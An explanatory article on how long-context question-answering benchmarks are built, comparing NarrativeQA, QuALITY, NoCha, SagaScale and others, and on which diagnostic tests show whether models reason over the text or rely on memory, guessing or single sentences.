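# How long-context question-answering benchmarks are built, and which design choices make them test reasoning over the text

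## What is a long-context question-answering benchmark, and what must it rule out?

A long-context question-answering benchmark tests how well a language model answers questions about a long text, such as a novel or a bundle of company reports. A scoring procedure compares each of the model's answers with one that the benchmark's builders consider correct, and the score is usually the share of questions the model gets right. The meaning of that score depends on how the builders made the questions, because a model can often answer correctly without doing the reading a question was meant to require.

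### Tokens, items and answer formats

Models process text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly three-quarters of a word, so 100,000 tokens come to about 75,000 words, the length of a shortish novel. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can work with in one request. Earlier models took 8,000 tokens at a time, according to Google's *Long context*, whereas 1 million tokens hold about eight English novels of average length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model*, trace the growth among open-source models from 2,000 tokens in April 2023 to 2 million in February 2024. A window of 1 million tokens is now ordinary, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists it for Claude Fable 5.2 and several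 other recent models. Long-context benchmarks test how well a model uses the text in its window, which the window's size doesn't measure.

Each item in a benchmark consists of a text, a question about it and a reference answer. The context is the text given to the model with the question. The evidence is the passages in the context that support the reference answer. Some builders record which passages these are in an evidence label. Benchmarks vary considerably in size and material. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes two current ones, AA-LCR and Loong. AA-LCR has 100 human-written questions over sets of documents that average about 100,000 tokens. Loong has 1,600 questions that typically depend on several complete financial reports, legal cases or academic papers.

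Some benchmarks let the model answer in free text, which is closest to ordinary use but hard to score, since "her brother" and "Thomas" may both be right. Builders either count the words the answer shares with a reference answer or use a second model as a judge. For *SagaScale*, a benchmark of 1,124 questions about 103 full-length novels, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and compared its verdicts with their own on 100 answers. The agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also checked 100 benchmark items by hand and found 95 fully correct, so even a flawless reader could lose a few points.

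Multiple choice removes the scoring problem, but a blind guess is right a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with true-or-false claims. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) therefore collects claims about novels in pairs, one true and one false, so that a model that guesses at random gets both right only a quarter of the time. Its writers were told to favour false claims that are partly true. In the example they were given, a woman marries an art broker "despite" her ties with another man, but in the book the marriage came before those ties. Some benchmarks can be run as either free text or multiple choice, including NovelQA, which has 2,305 questions on 89 novels (*Tagging-Augmented Generation*, 2025).

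### Where the format comes from

Long-context question-answering benchmarks descend from reading-comprehension tests with much shorter texts, where most questions could be answered from a single sentence. SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from Wikipedia, has over 100,000 questions, and each answer is a segment of the passage. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, examined 50 of these questions and found that 92% of the answerable ones needed only one sentence. SQuAD passages average just five sentences, but the result was similar for TriviaQA, where documents average 488. In a sample of 50 TriviaQA questions, one or two sentences were enough for 95% of the answerable ones. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, concluded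 that systems that did well on a large set of news articles of about 800 tokens also behaved mostly like single-sentence extractors. An exception was *MCTest*, for which Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) asked online workers to write children's stories of 150 to 300 words with four questions each. At least two of the four had to require several sentences, though the only check was a box the workers ticked themselves. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, suspected that questions needed so little text because annotators typically wrote them with the passage in front of them, so they had their own writers work from plot summaries instead.

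### One item and four ways to get it right

Suppose a benchmark builder takes a novel of 100,000 tokens and asks who sent the anonymous letters to the mayor. The reference answer is Odile Marsh, the pharmacist. Around token 9,000, the mayor notices that every capital R in the letters lacks its right leg. Around token 83,000, a delivery boy types a label on Odile's typewriter, and the R on the label has the same defect. Neither passage names the sender. The scope of the evidence is the amount of text it takes up, here perhaps 300 tokens, or 0.3% of the book. Its dispersion is the distance between the passages, here about 74,000 tokens.

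A model may get this right by remembering the book. If the novel is old or popular, the training data probably included it, along with reviews and study guides that reveal the plot. Under what *MemoReason* (2026) calls the strong parametric shortcut hypothesis, the model recalls an answer stored in its parameters during training instead of working through the intermediate steps.

A model may also guess the answer from the options. Suppose the item is multiple choice and the options are the mayor's infant son, a passing tourist, the ferry's cook and "Odile Marsh, whose shop the mayor tried to close". A model can pick Marsh without reading the text, because she is the only one with a motive. Word matching can also give the answer away. Richardson and colleagues noticed that if only one of four answers to "What is the name of the dog?" occurs in the story, it must be the right one. For most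 of their stories, they therefore required that whenever the correct answer appears in the story, at least two of the wrong ones appear there too.

A single sentence can also give away the answer. Around token 96,000, Odile's brother says, "It was you who sent the mayor those letters." The builder wrote the question from the two typewriter passages and forgot this line. This mistake is easy to make because a novel with a secret tends to state it outright before the end. A model that finds the line has used the text, but it has only taken the answer from one sentence, as a reader can with a SQuAD passage.

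The fourth way is to connect the broken R in the letters with the broken R in the pharmacy, and only this is reasoning over the context. All four ways produce the same answer, "Odile Marsh", and earn the same point, so the benchmark's builder can't tell from the score which one was used.

### Three diagnostic tests

Researchers separate these routes by asking the same question again with less text. The closed-book test gives the model only the question and any answer options. It exposes remembering and guessing but does not distinguish between them. The idea predates long contexts. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, found that models that saw only the question, or only the passage, often did surprisingly well. Builders now use the test as a filter. *RECON* (2026) puts each of 1,604 questions to three models without the case files and flags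 a question for removal when at least two of them commit to the right answer, so one lucky guess is not enough to remove it. As the paper points out, this filtering guarantees that the same three models have a low closed-book score on the remaining 1,414 questions, so that score is not independent evidence that the benchmark is clean.

In the retrieval test, a search tool cuts the text into pieces, ranks them by similarity to the question and passes only the top few to the model. The search will probably find the telling sentence, the brother's line, because it mentions the mayor and the letters, as the question does. The cough-syrup passage mentions neither and will probably rank low. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) used an early test of a similar kind, checking how often the answer lay in the one sentence most similar to the question. In most of the datasets,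 it often did.

Du and colleagues ran the retrieval test on novels that average over 250,000 tokens. Given three 512-token pieces, well under 1% of a typical book, the models answered 48.1% of the questions on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 50.1% this way and 79.6% with the full text. Memory explains little of this, since no model exceeded 11.7% in the closed-book test. So a few short passages suffice for about half of the questions. A failed retrieval test is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a passage that would have been enough. When Du and colleagues let the models search repeatedly, at least one model solved 72.6% of the questions that none had solved from the fixed three pieces.

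The evidence-only test, which many papers call the "oracle" condition, gives the model only the labelled evidence. It checks whether the labelled passages are sufficient and whether the model can combine them when it doesn't have to find them first. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) uses it this way to separate reasoning failures from retrieval failures. A model that fails with the two typewriter passages but succeeds with the whole novel must have used something else from the book, or from memory.

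For a model that has only one route open to it, the invented item would come out like this:

| Route | Closed-book | Retrieval | Evidence-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering the book | right | right | right |
| Guessing from the question or options | right | right | right |
| Finding the telling sentence | wrong | right, if the search finds it | wrong |
| Combining both passages | wrong | right, if the search finds both | right |

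The evidence-only column applies if the builder labelled the two typewriter passages but overlooked the brother's line. If the builder had labelled that line too, the test would not have ruled out the telling-sentence route.

Few benchmarks report all of these conditions, although *AuthTrace* (2026) runs them side by side. In one part of *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions over Wikipedia passages. The study scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the reference. The model scored 0.241 with no text, 0.590 with three retrieved pieces, 0.733 with the full context and 0.767 with the labelled evidence alone. A leaderboard would show only the full-context score, although the model reached about a third of it without any text.

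Xia divides the gain in score from the context by the gain from the labelled evidence, measuring both gains against the score with no text.

R = (S_context − S_none) / (S_evidence − S_none)

On the averages above, R is 0.94 for the full context and 0.66 for the retrieved pieces. Xia computes R within groups of similar questions and averages over the groups where the evidence helps, which gives 0.906 and 0.639. Subtracting the score without the text shows how much a system gained from reading. If two systems both score 0.60 with the text, but one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50, the first gained 0.50 from reading and the second gained 0.10.

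The ratio was meaningless for 9 of the 38 groups because the labelled evidence did not raise the score. All nine consisted of comparison questions, on which the model scored 0.698 both with no text and with the evidence. This is probably because a question such as "which of these two magazines is older?" names both candidates, so a guess is right half the time.

Xia states explicitly that these results are behavioural and that claims about the model's internal computation need a different kind of experiment. In the harbour novel, a model that finds the brother's line and a model that connects the two typewriters both answer correctly with the book and incorrectly without it. The drop proves that both needed the text, but not that either reasoned over it. Even a pass on the evidence-only test shows only that the model can combine the passages when it is given nothing else. Given the whole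 novel, the same model may still rely on the brother's line.

### The builder's decisions, in order

What these benchmarks can reveal depends mostly on choices made before any model is tested. The builder chooses a text, then a question writer, then whether and how to label the evidence, then an answer format, and finally the checks that an item must pass. For example, *HMARS* (2026) builds a small benchmark from 29 English documents of 20,000 to 120,000 tokens to test a memory system. The builders instruct GPT-5.1 to pick three to five facts from different sections and write a question that needs all of them. The same model supplies a reference answer and lists the smallest set of passages that supports it. The builders then divide each document into chunks of 1,024 tokens and keep a question only if its evidence falls in at least four of them, which leaves 195 questions. This last check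 covers only the listed passages, so a question can still pass if a sentence elsewhere in the document gives the answer away.

Choosing fiction as the source text guards against memorised answers only if models have not already seen it in training. Richardson and colleagues chose fiction so that the answer would be found only in the story, and this worked because their stories were new. Du and colleagues chose it to reduce the risk of memorised answers, but their novels were already published, many of them in the public domain, and had often appeared in models' training data. Checks run after the questions are written, so they can only discard bad ones. The SagaScale pipeline generated 11,584 questions and kept 1,124, and the closed-book filter removed most of the rest.

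## What does a benchmark test when its questions are written from summaries?

For NarrativeQA (2017), Kočiský and colleagues had question writers work from plot summaries of about 660 tokens so that the writers would not rephrase sentences from the story. The model has to answer from the story itself, which averages about 60,000 tokens.

### From plot summary to question

The builders started with books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and film scripts from the web, in roughly equal numbers. They matched each one by title to a plot summary on Wikipedia and had people confirm the match, because a novel and its film adaptation can share a title but differ in plot. This left 1,567 stories.

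Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then each wrote ten questions and answers from a summary. The instructions told them to write for imagined students who had read the story but not the summary. They had to use their own words, and the task page blocked copying. They were also told to avoid yes-or-no questions and questions about the author or the actors. In a second round, workers saw the summary and a question, and either wrote a second reference answer or marked the question as unanswerable. They marked 2.3% of the questions as unanswerable. The finished set has 46,765 questions, about 30 per story, and the average answer is under five words long.

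The builders expected questions written from summaries to make the model use several parts of the story, because a summary sentence often condenses scenes that lie far apart. One of their examples, from the film *Jacob's Ladder*, asks which injury kills the main character. He is bayoneted in the stomach early in the script, but the reader learns only at the end that the wound was fatal. The builders also expected the questions to share less wording with the story. According to the summary of *Ghostbusters II*, Dana has had a son, Oscar. In the script, a man makes faces at a baby and tells Dana that she has a good-looking kid. A search for the words of the question "How is Oscar related to Dana?" is unlikely to find a sentence that answers it.

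Writing questions from summaries guarantees neither benefit. The summary of the novel with the anonymous letters might include the sentence "The mayor learns that the pharmacist, Odile Marsh, sent the letters." A worker who saw only this sentence would ask who sent the letters, and so would a builder who had studied the two typewriter passages. But the worker can't tell whether the book reveals the sender through the typewriters or through the brother's remark. NarrativeQA also has no evidence labels, so nobody can run the evidence-only test on it without first finding the relevant passages.

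### How much of the story the questions need

The difference in wording shows up in a simple count. About 44% of the answers occur word for word in the summary, but only 30% occur word for word in the story. The builders also ran the systems of the time on both texts. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in the same order but with gaps allowed. On the test questions, the scores out of 100 were:

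| System | Summary | Full story |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no text | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Attention Sum Reader, which picks answer words from the text one at a time | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Span model, which copies one stretch of the text | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Closest stretch of text, found with the reference answer in hand | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| Second worker's answer, written from the summary | 57.0 | – |

The span model's score fell from 36 on summaries to 6 on full stories, although the stories often contained usable wording to copy. A search given the reference answer did almost as well on stories as on summaries, partly because short answers such as characters' names appear throughout a long book. The span model had to work without the answer and could not process a whole story, so a retrieval tool first selected 200-word passages. If the tool missed the right passage, the model had no suitable wording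 to copy. The fall therefore reflects the weakness of retrieval in 2017 at least as much as any reasoning the questions require.

The builders also set a ranking task. A system orders all the answers that workers wrote for one story, about 30 of them, and scores 1/r if the right one is in place r. A random order averages 0.133. The model with no text scored 0.202, and the reader with retrieved passages scored 0.179 at best. The model with no text can't have memorized the stories, since it trained on different ones. It had probably learned which kinds of answer go with which kinds of question. For example, a question that starts with "who" rules out most answers that aren't people. The reader with passages scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L, so the retrieved text helped it, but only a little.

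Low scores like these prove that the task was hard for the systems of the day. Whether the questions need much of the story is a separate matter, and here the support is thin. Kočiský and colleagues looked through the questions for three titles, *Ghostbusters II*, *Airplane* and *Jacob's Ladder*. They reported that most questions needed a stretch of at least several paragraphs, and that some needed several separate stretches. They gave no counts, and all three titles are films, although half of the set consists of books. The one example from a book that they print points the other way. It asks in what year Rogers wakes from his long sleep. The answer, 2419, is in a single paragraph of the story, and the book's title is *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*

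Zemlyanskiy, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *ReadTwice*, indirectly measured whether NarrativeQA questions require information from different parts of a book. Their model reads a book in segments of 512 tokens and stores a compressed record of the names in each. It then reads every segment again with access to the records from the others. When they cut off that access, ROUGE-L fell from 22.7 to 21.9, and BLEU-1, another word-overlap score, fell from 21.1 to 18.4. They took this as a sign that the questions generally do require such information. The drop is small for such a strong claim, since a model that never combined two segments kept most of its score. But even the complete model scored far below the human ROUGE-L of 57. It may have succeeded mainly on easy questions that can be answered from a single segment, in which case the experiment is little evidence about the others.

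*INDAQA2* (Gioffré, Moroni and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of writing questions, using 461 Italian literary works. For 362 of them, a language model wrote questions from the Wikipedia summary. The other 99 had no summary, so the model wrote most of their questions from passages of 20 consecutive sentences. The researchers gave the systems the first 10,000 words of a book, the first 50,000 or all of it. They scored answers with METEOR, a word-overlap measure that also counts synonyms and shared word stems as matches.

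Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gained 5 points on the summary questions (from 25.6 to 30.7) and 16 on the passage questions (from 18.7 to 34.2) when given the whole book instead of the first 10,000 words. The larger Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers lacked the resources to run on whole books, gained 2 and 19 points when given 50,000 words instead of 10,000. So these models achieved most of their score on summary questions without most of the text.

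One reason is that the books differ. Those with summaries average 26,000 words and the others 58,000, so a cut at 10,000 words removes a smaller share of the books with summaries. Books with a Wikipedia summary are also likely to be better known. A small gain also doesn't prove that a question needs little text. INDAQA2 has a third kind of question, which the model wrote from three passages from the beginning, middle and end of a book. On these the 8B model gained only 2 points from the full text, perhaps because it couldn't combine the passages, or because METEOR is a poor measure of answers that average 24 words. The same problem may affect the summary questions to some degree.

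### Errors that come in with the summary

Nobody who worked on NarrativeQA's questions checked the answers against the stories. For each question, two workers wrote reference answers from the same summary, so an error in the summary could make both answers wrong in the same way.

In *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024), Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 of the questions, giving it the full book or script. Judge models that saw only the reference answers put its accuracy at about 65%. A judge that had the whole text scored it higher. The researchers checked the responses by hand and found many wrong reference answers, which they traced to the Wikipedia summaries, but they don't give a count. The judge with the whole text was also Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it was grading its own answers, but the errors that the researchers confirmed by hand don't depend on its scores.

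An, Gong and colleagues (2023) met a similar problem when they built *L-Eval*, a test suite that combines older long-text datasets, including NarrativeQA. Many questions in these datasets had no answer in the text. They asked the model Claude-100k to answer every question and explain its answer, then rewrote or removed questions where its answer was very different from the reference answer or where it found no answer in the text.

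*LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) is the most thorough repair of NarrativeQA. Bonomo and colleagues began with its test set of 355 stories and 10,557 questions and removed all the films, which left 177 books. Eight of these were paired with the summary of a different work, despite the original matching check. Their 320 questions were unanswerable, so even a perfect reader would have lost about 3% of the whole test. Bonomo and colleagues removed these eight books, along with 20 plays and 11 works that weren't narratives, which left 138 books with 4,223 questions.

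They then had Claude 3.5 Haiku compare every question and answer with the summary and correct what it judged faulty. It changed 1,608 of the 4,223, or 38%. Some of the originals were plainly wrong. One question asks how Zuleika, the heroine of a novel set in Oxford, chooses to leave the city, and one of its two reference answers was "All of the undergraduate students." Another asked why a new ship came from Liverpool, when it was a new crew that came. But the 38% can't be taken as NarrativeQA's error rate, because two of the researchers reviewed 583 questions from 20 books and found that the model had often reworded acceptable items.

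The same review covered 176 altered items. About 95% were correct when the model had changed only the question or only the answers, compared with 65% when it had changed both. The researchers therefore dropped all 308 items with both changes from the test set. They also removed 130 near-duplicate questions, leaving 3,785.

All of these corrections used the summary as the standard. Under the guidelines, an acceptable answer contains only information found in the summary, so a true detail from the book counts as a fault if the summary omits it. The clean-up catches bad grammar, muddled answers and questions based on a misreading of the summary, but it can't catch the errors that Bohnet and colleagues found, because those come from mistakes in the summary itself.

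### Scoring answers that can be put in many ways

Even two workers who had read the same summary worded their answers so differently that the second's scored only 57 on ROUGE-L against the first's. With language models, answer length also affects word-overlap scores. An and colleagues found that Claude-100k's answers to NarrativeQA questions were on average 127 words longer than the references and scored 10.4 out of 100 on word overlap. When they told the model how many words the reference had, the score rose to 19.1, but a GPT-4 judge that compared its answers with another model's preferred them less often, 58% of the time instead of 69%.

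Bonomo and colleagues tested which metrics agree with people. Seven models answered 500 questions from NarrativeQA and 500 from LiteraryQA, and two of the researchers rated all 7,000 answers from 1 to 5. For each metric they then computed Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the metric ranks the seven models exactly as the people did, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The judges were language models that saw the question, the reference answers and, in one version, the summary.

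| Metric | NarrativeQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| METEOR | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Prometheus 2 7B as judge | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Prometheus 2 7B with summary | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with summary | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 with summary | 0.51 | 0.56 |

ROUGE-L was close to useless for ranking the seven models on LiteraryQA, even with the corrected questions. The choice of metric can greatly change a model's rank. NExtLong-8B, a small model, came first by ROUGE-L but last by scores from Prometheus, a small open model trained to grade answers, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from sixth by ROUGE-L to first by Prometheus scores.

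The finer differences in the table are not reliable. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes τ by about 0.1. The 95% interval is 0.14 to 0.81 for METEOR on LiteraryQA and 0.33 to 0.98 for Prometheus with the summary. In Bonomo and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 without the summary and Sonnet with it agreed with people slightly less on LiteraryQA than on NarrativeQA, yet they write that every judge agreed better on LiteraryQA and take this as proof that the clean-up worked. The summary, however, helped all three judges on both datasets. It lets a judge accept a good answer that differs from the references, though a judge that relies on a faulty summary will still mark down a model that read the book correctly.

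### What summaries leave out and what models remember

Thirty questions on a 660-token summary is one for every 22 tokens, or roughly one per sentence. The questions therefore cover the summary densely but miss everything in the story that the summary leaves out. A minor character or passing remark can't become a question unless a Wikipedia editor included it. Characters are also most likely to talk again later about major plot events, as Odile's brother does, so the answer to a summary question may well appear in several places, some more explicit than others. QuALITY, a later benchmark, avoids being limited to what a summary includes by having its question writers read the whole text.

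A model may also have read the summary in training, and a few hundred words about a plot are easier to recall than a novel. How much this helps depends on how famous the book is. Bohnet and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write about 1,000 questions on each of two novels and answer them without the text. It got 87.7% right for *Les Misérables* and 27.3% for *The Wild Huntress*, an obscure novel by Mayne Reid. With the full text it scored 92.2% and 90.0%, so the text added less than 5 points for *Les Misérables*. The model wrote these questions from the novels themselves, so the gap is due to the books' fame and not to the use of summaries.

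Closed-book models do less well on NarrativeQA. When Bohnet and colleagues ranked systems by the quality of their answers, the models without the text came near the bottom, below those with retrieved passages and well below Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole story. The ranking shows that the text improved the answers, but not how many questions the closed-book models got right from memory.

SagaScale, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives a better idea of the scale of the problem, because Du and colleagues deliberately based its questions on public pages and then removed the ones that models could answer from memory. As in NarrativeQA, the question writer is given an outside page that the model under test doesn't get. Here the writer is a language model, DeepSeek-R1, and it is also given parts of the book. The pipeline takes sections from a novel's page on Wikipedia, or on the Chinese encyclopedia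 Baidu Baike, and discards those about matters outside the story, such as film adaptations. Another model breaks each remaining section into short statements, and a search tool finds the three book passages closest to each statement. DeepSeek-R1 then writes a question from the section and the passages together, so it has at least some of the novel's text to work from for each question.

The builders put the candidate questions through three filters. First, a model with web search had to confirm each answer online. Next, the question's keywords had to return at least 0.01% as many Google results as those of the most popular question on the same book. Finally, four strong models tried to answer without the book, and the builders removed any question that at least one of them got right. This last filter removed most of the candidates, so for well over half of the questions that passed the first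 two, at least one leading model of 2025 must have answered correctly from memory or by guessing.

The first two filters made this more likely. If the web confirms a question's answer and its keywords return many results, people have discussed it online, and models could have learned the answer in training. The popularity filter also favours questions about the main plot. In the builders' examples, it kept a question about why the defence couldn't prove that a character meant to obtain arsenic, and dropped one about the direction travellers must take for the longer but easier route between two places. The builders considered the second question too obscure for a real user to ask, but its answer is the kind of detail that a model would have to find in the book.

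Neither the web check nor the popularity filter tests how much of the novel a question needs. Only the instructions for DeepSeek-R1 addressed this, by asking for questions that draw on several passages "or different parts of the same passage". The second option allows questions that one passage can answer, which may be part of why models answered almost half of SagaScale's questions correctly from three retrieved passages.

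## What changes when the question writers have read the whole text?

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had people read a whole text before writing questions about it. They kept this affordable by choosing short texts. The 381 texts average about 5,000 tokens, a twelfth the length of a NarrativeQA story. Three-quarters of them are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction.

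### Writers, readers and a 45-second limit

The researchers hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had a degree or work experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each article, and each writer wrote ten questions about it, with four answer options per question. The researchers asked for unambiguous questions that draw on several parts of the text. After each round of writing, the writers learned how other people had done on their questions, and they earned bonuses for the ones that proved hard.

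Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then answered the questions under two conditions. In the untimed check, three or five people read the whole article, answered all 20 questions on it and judged whether each question was clear and had a single best answer. A question stayed in the set only if most of them chose the same answer and most considered the question sound. This left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

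The other check, which Pang and colleagues call speed validation, used five more workers per question. Each worker first saw the question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim the article or search it for a word. The article then disappeared, and the worker had five seconds to choose an answer. Workers earned 20 cents for each right answer. Questions that most of the five got wrong went into the hard subset, which makes up 49.9% of the benchmark.

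Pang and colleagues reasoned that a question does not require a broad understanding of a text if a person can answer it by skimming or by searching for a phrase. They tested this on people because the models of 2021 did so badly on these questions that their failures would have told the writers very little. The original scores were:

| Who answered, and with what | All questions | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
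| Best model, question and options only | 43.3% | 38.2% |
| Same model, with 300 words found by a search tool | 55.4% | 46.1% |
| Majority of three new readers, whole article | 93.5% | 89.1% |

The model in the table could not take in a whole article, so part of its 38-point deficit comes from text it never received. The model scores are also outdated. Two years later, GPT-4 got 82% on a sample of questions, mostly from QuALITY, that An and colleagues included in L-Eval.

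### Does a question that people can't skim make a model reason?

At about 250 words a minute, a person can read some 170 words in 40 seconds, and a typical QuALITY article has nearly 4,000. A timed worker's best hope is therefore to search for a word from the question and land near the answer. If, in the novel with the anonymous letters, Odile's brother had only said "So it was you" in a conversation about the mayor's post, a search for "letters" might turn up dozens of places but not this one. The timed worker would run out of time, even though the answer would still be in one short exchange. A model that processes the whole text has no such time limit and doesn't need the exact word to find the passage.

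The people in the untimed check also estimated how much of the article each question needed. Their estimates barely differ between the hard and easy halves of the set, so they give little evidence that speed validation picked out questions that depend on more of the text. In the hard subset, 26% of the ratings were for a third of the article or more, compared with 22% among the easy questions, and 19% of the ratings in the hard subset were for only a sentence or two. The raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so a difference of 4 points means little.

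An and colleagues went through about 200 QuALITY questions by hand for L-Eval and concluded that extracting paragraphs from the text was enough to solve most of them. They give no count, but the ratings from QuALITY's own readers support this conclusion. In about three-quarters of those ratings, the reader judged that the question needed less than a third of the article. To make the model use the whole text, An and colleagues added a few questions, such as how many words the story contains, that can be answered without understanding the story but require going through all of it.

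They also compared GPT-3.5 with and without retrieval. It scored 59% with retrieved pieces and 61% with the full story. These scores are weaker support for their conclusion than they appear to be, because the model with retrieval still read more than half of each story. It received four pieces of about 1,000 tokens each, and the stories averaged about 7,200 tokens.

Pang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the questions require reasoning over the full passage. They searched each article with the correct answer instead of the question and gave the models the 300 words that matched it best. The top score was 78.3%, about 15 points below that of the human readers. The gap doesn't establish their conclusion, because a model from 2021 could easily misread the right paragraph, and the sentences most similar to an answer don't always support it. The search may also have inflated the score,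 since it favours text that resembles the right option. Still, a score of 78% from less than a tenth of the article suggests that many of the questions don't need the rest.

Speed validation removes many questions that people can answer by matching words. Across the whole set, choosing the option that shares the most words with the article gives 26.6% accuracy, barely above chance. Speed validation is less effective at removing questions that can be guessed from the options alone. The model that saw no article still scored 38% on the hard subset, where random guessing gives 25%, even though the timed workers also saw the options and questions with a giveaway option should usually have ended up among the easy ones.

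### Two claims for one point

NoCha, the benchmark of paired claims in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, extends the approach to whole novels. To avoid paying for the reading, its builders recruited 23 people who had already read the books. These readers named recent novels they knew. The final set covers 63 novels from 2023 and 2024 and four classics, averaging 127,000 tokens. The readers wrote 1,001 pairs, each about a single event or character, and explained the difference between the two claims. In about 30% of the pairs, a language model had drafted one of the claims. Other people who had read six of the books then judged 152 claims and agreed with the label on 148.

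NoCha's project page gives an example from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. In the true claim, Nusis can't work out which portal is opened by a key found in a wooden chest. In the false claim, she can. The key is actually the cure for a poison, so there is no portal to identify. One model labeled the true claim false, giving the incorrect reason that the key was not found in the chest. It also labeled the false claim false, but without disputing that the key came from the chest. The model would have earned a point if the benchmark had contained only the false claim, but it earned none under paired scoring.

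If a model's errors on true and false claims are independent, its expected score on pairs is a product:

pair accuracy = accuracy on true claims × accuracy on false claims

If errors on the two claims in a pair are independent, random guessing gets both right in 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of pairs, and a model that is right on 70% of true claims and 70% of false claims gets 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. But errors need not be independent. The same model would get 70% of pairs if it always missed both claims or neither, and only 40% if it never missed both. A model that always answers "false" is right on half of the claims but gets no pairs.

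The published counts for models from 2024 make it possible to check which of these cases applies:

| Model | True claims right | False claims right | Pairs expected if errors are independent | Pairs right | Same verdict on both claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 55.8% | 41.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 46.2% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
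| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 55.6% |

All four models judged both claims in a pair correctly less often than they would have if their errors were independent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 69% of single claims correctly, but in more than half of the pairs it gave both claims the same verdict, usually "false". Paired scoring penalises this pattern, which scoring single claims would largely hide.

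The scoring rule doesn't check whether a model had good reasons for two correct verdicts. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for claims about books they knew. Of the 69 claims in this sample that GPT-4o labelled correctly, 15 (22%) had a faulty explanation. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share was 66%. In one case GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who helped a character dispose of a body, but supported its verdict with a quotation that isn't in the book. These figures are for single claims. The share is probably lower among pairs with two correct verdicts, but the researchers don't report it.

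### How much of a novel the claims need

For 121 pairs from eight books, annotators recorded how much of the text a reader needs in order to judge the claims. The researchers then compared the scores of six commercial models given the full book with those of GPT-4o given only excerpts of about 285 words:

| Text needed | Share of pairs | Six models, full book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
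|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

Scores fall as the claims require more text, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because the top row covers only 15 pairs. The results with excerpts support the annotators' labels. Going from 5 excerpts to 25 raised GPT-4o's score by 21 points on the pairs that need one passage, but by only 3 points on those that need the whole book. QuALITY has no comparable evidence linking its readers' estimates to model behaviour.

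GPT-4o was not guessing at random, although its 26% in the bottom row is close to the 25% expected from random guessing. With five excerpts it accepted few claims, true or false, and over the whole benchmark it correctly judged 90% of the false claims and 34% of the true ones. A model that can't find support for a claim tends to call it false. With 50 excerpts, which on average make up 17% of a book, it got 49.7% of all pairs right, more than any other model did with the full text.

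NoCha's builders keep most of it private and run new models on it themselves. The public part, which contains claims about classic novels, no longer tests much reading. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, judging these claims one at a time without the books, got 80.2% right, where chance is 50%.

### Backstories that the book doesn't contain

Yu and colleagues designed their own benchmark around events that the novel never describes. A model reads an invented backstory for a character and judges whether it fits the book. In one backstory, Eustace Scrubb from the Narnia books was born in London, which is contradicted by a single statement that he was born in Cambridge. In another, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, travels to India, where he secretly studies an ancient medical text and begins to build his expertise in poisons. The annotators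 rejected this backstory mainly because Faria shows no knowledge of medicine or poisons anywhere in the novel, and no single passage can establish that.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote the backstories for 40 characters from 13 books. Four people then labelled the 795 items, working only on books they had read several times. They still had to consult the text, so each item took about ten minutes.

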